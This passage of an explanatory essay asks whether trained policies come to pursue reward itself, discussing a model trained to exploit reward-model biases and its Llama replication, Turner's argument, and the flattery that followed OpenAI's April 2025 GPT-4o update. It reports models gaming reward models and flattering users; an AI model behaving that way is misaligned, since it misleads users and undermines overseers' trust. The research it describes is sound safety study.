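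The invented documents still described the held-out biases, so the model may have learned to follow anything in those documents, regardless of its connection to reward models. A further test gave the model several news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. That article attributed the preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. If the model's target is the reward model's score, it should follow the preference more often when the article attributes it to a reward model.

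The Llama model did so only slightly more often, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In Anthropic's original model, built on Claude Haiku, the gap between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points during training. The evidence for a general goal of pleasing reward models is therefore stronger in the original than in the replication.

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the Llama model with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary Llama. One feature was active both when the model exploited several quite different biases, such as recommending films and adding needless decimal places, and when it processed the invented documents. This suggests that the model connects these behaviors with what it learned about reward models. But in ordinary Llama, the feature is mainly active on technical text, including chemistry and machine learning. The researchers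 did not test whether switching the feature off would stop the behaviors, and they don't know whether finding it would have led an auditor to the objective.

### Whether a policy comes to pursue reward

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made a well-known argument that policies don't normally end up like this. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely by strengthening whatever computation produced them. If a policy praised the café plan out of a habit of opening with compliments, a high score strengthens that habit. The update doesn't require the policy to represent the score, let alone pursue it.

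On this view, reward itself can become a goal only if considerations about reward already influence some of the policy's high-scoring actions. Turner compares this with a person who knows that a drug would be highly rewarding but avoids it because of what he cares about now. He is describing what training tends to produce, and he allows that a policy could come to pursue reward under some conditions.

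The Anthropic model shows that such a policy is possible. It learned facts about reward models from documents, then used some that its later training had never rewarded it for using. This is hard to explain as a set of separate habits.

The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the conditions that Turner's argument requires. They wrote the documents and, for the Llama version, generated many of the training responses by explicitly instructing the model to maximise the reward model's score. DPO therefore strengthened behaviour that reasoning about reward was already producing. In an ordinary training run, a policy would have to start reasoning this way on its own. This isn't far-fetched, since language models read about reward models during pretraining, but the experiment doesn't show how often it happens.

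Inferring a target from scores can miss why a policy behaves as it does. Two policies trained on the same reward model could write the same flattering comment, one from habit and the other because of what it has learned about reward models. Neither the reward model's score nor the log ratio for that comment would distinguish the two policies. The news-article test could, because it changes what the policy is told about reward models and checks whether its behaviour changes to match.

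### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a deployed assistant whose developer linked a change in behaviour to a change in reward. The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI said can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. It also changed how the model used memory and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI said that together they weakened the primary reward signal.

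The episode gives some support to predicting behaviour from rewards. Someone who knew that OpenAI had started rewarding user approval would have expected more flattery, and flattery did increase. OpenAI also had access to the training runs and reward signals, so its assessment counts for more than an outsider's guess.

OpenAI's account is still an assessment after the fact, and it gives no results from a model trained the same way but without the thumbs signal, which would show how much of the flattery that signal caused. The prediction also depends on how the developer combined the signals, which an examiner couldn't learn from the thumbs signal alone.

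Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering response one point below a plain one, and the thumbs signal scores it two points above. If the developer multiplies the thumbs signal by $w$ and adds it to the primary signal, the flattering response scores $2w - 1$ points more than the plain one. With $\beta = 1$ and a policy that starts out flattering users 30% of the time, training on the sum lowers flattery to 21% if $w = 0.25$ and raises it to 41% if $w = 0.75$, even though the thumbs signal favours flattery equally in both cases.

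Inferring the reward from the policy is no easier, because flattery would also rise to 41% if $w$ stayed at 0.25 and the primary signal stopped penalising it. An outsider with GPT-4o's weights from before and after the update could use the log ratio to measure how far training had moved the model toward flattery, but not to tell whether OpenAI had rewarded flattery more or penalised it less.
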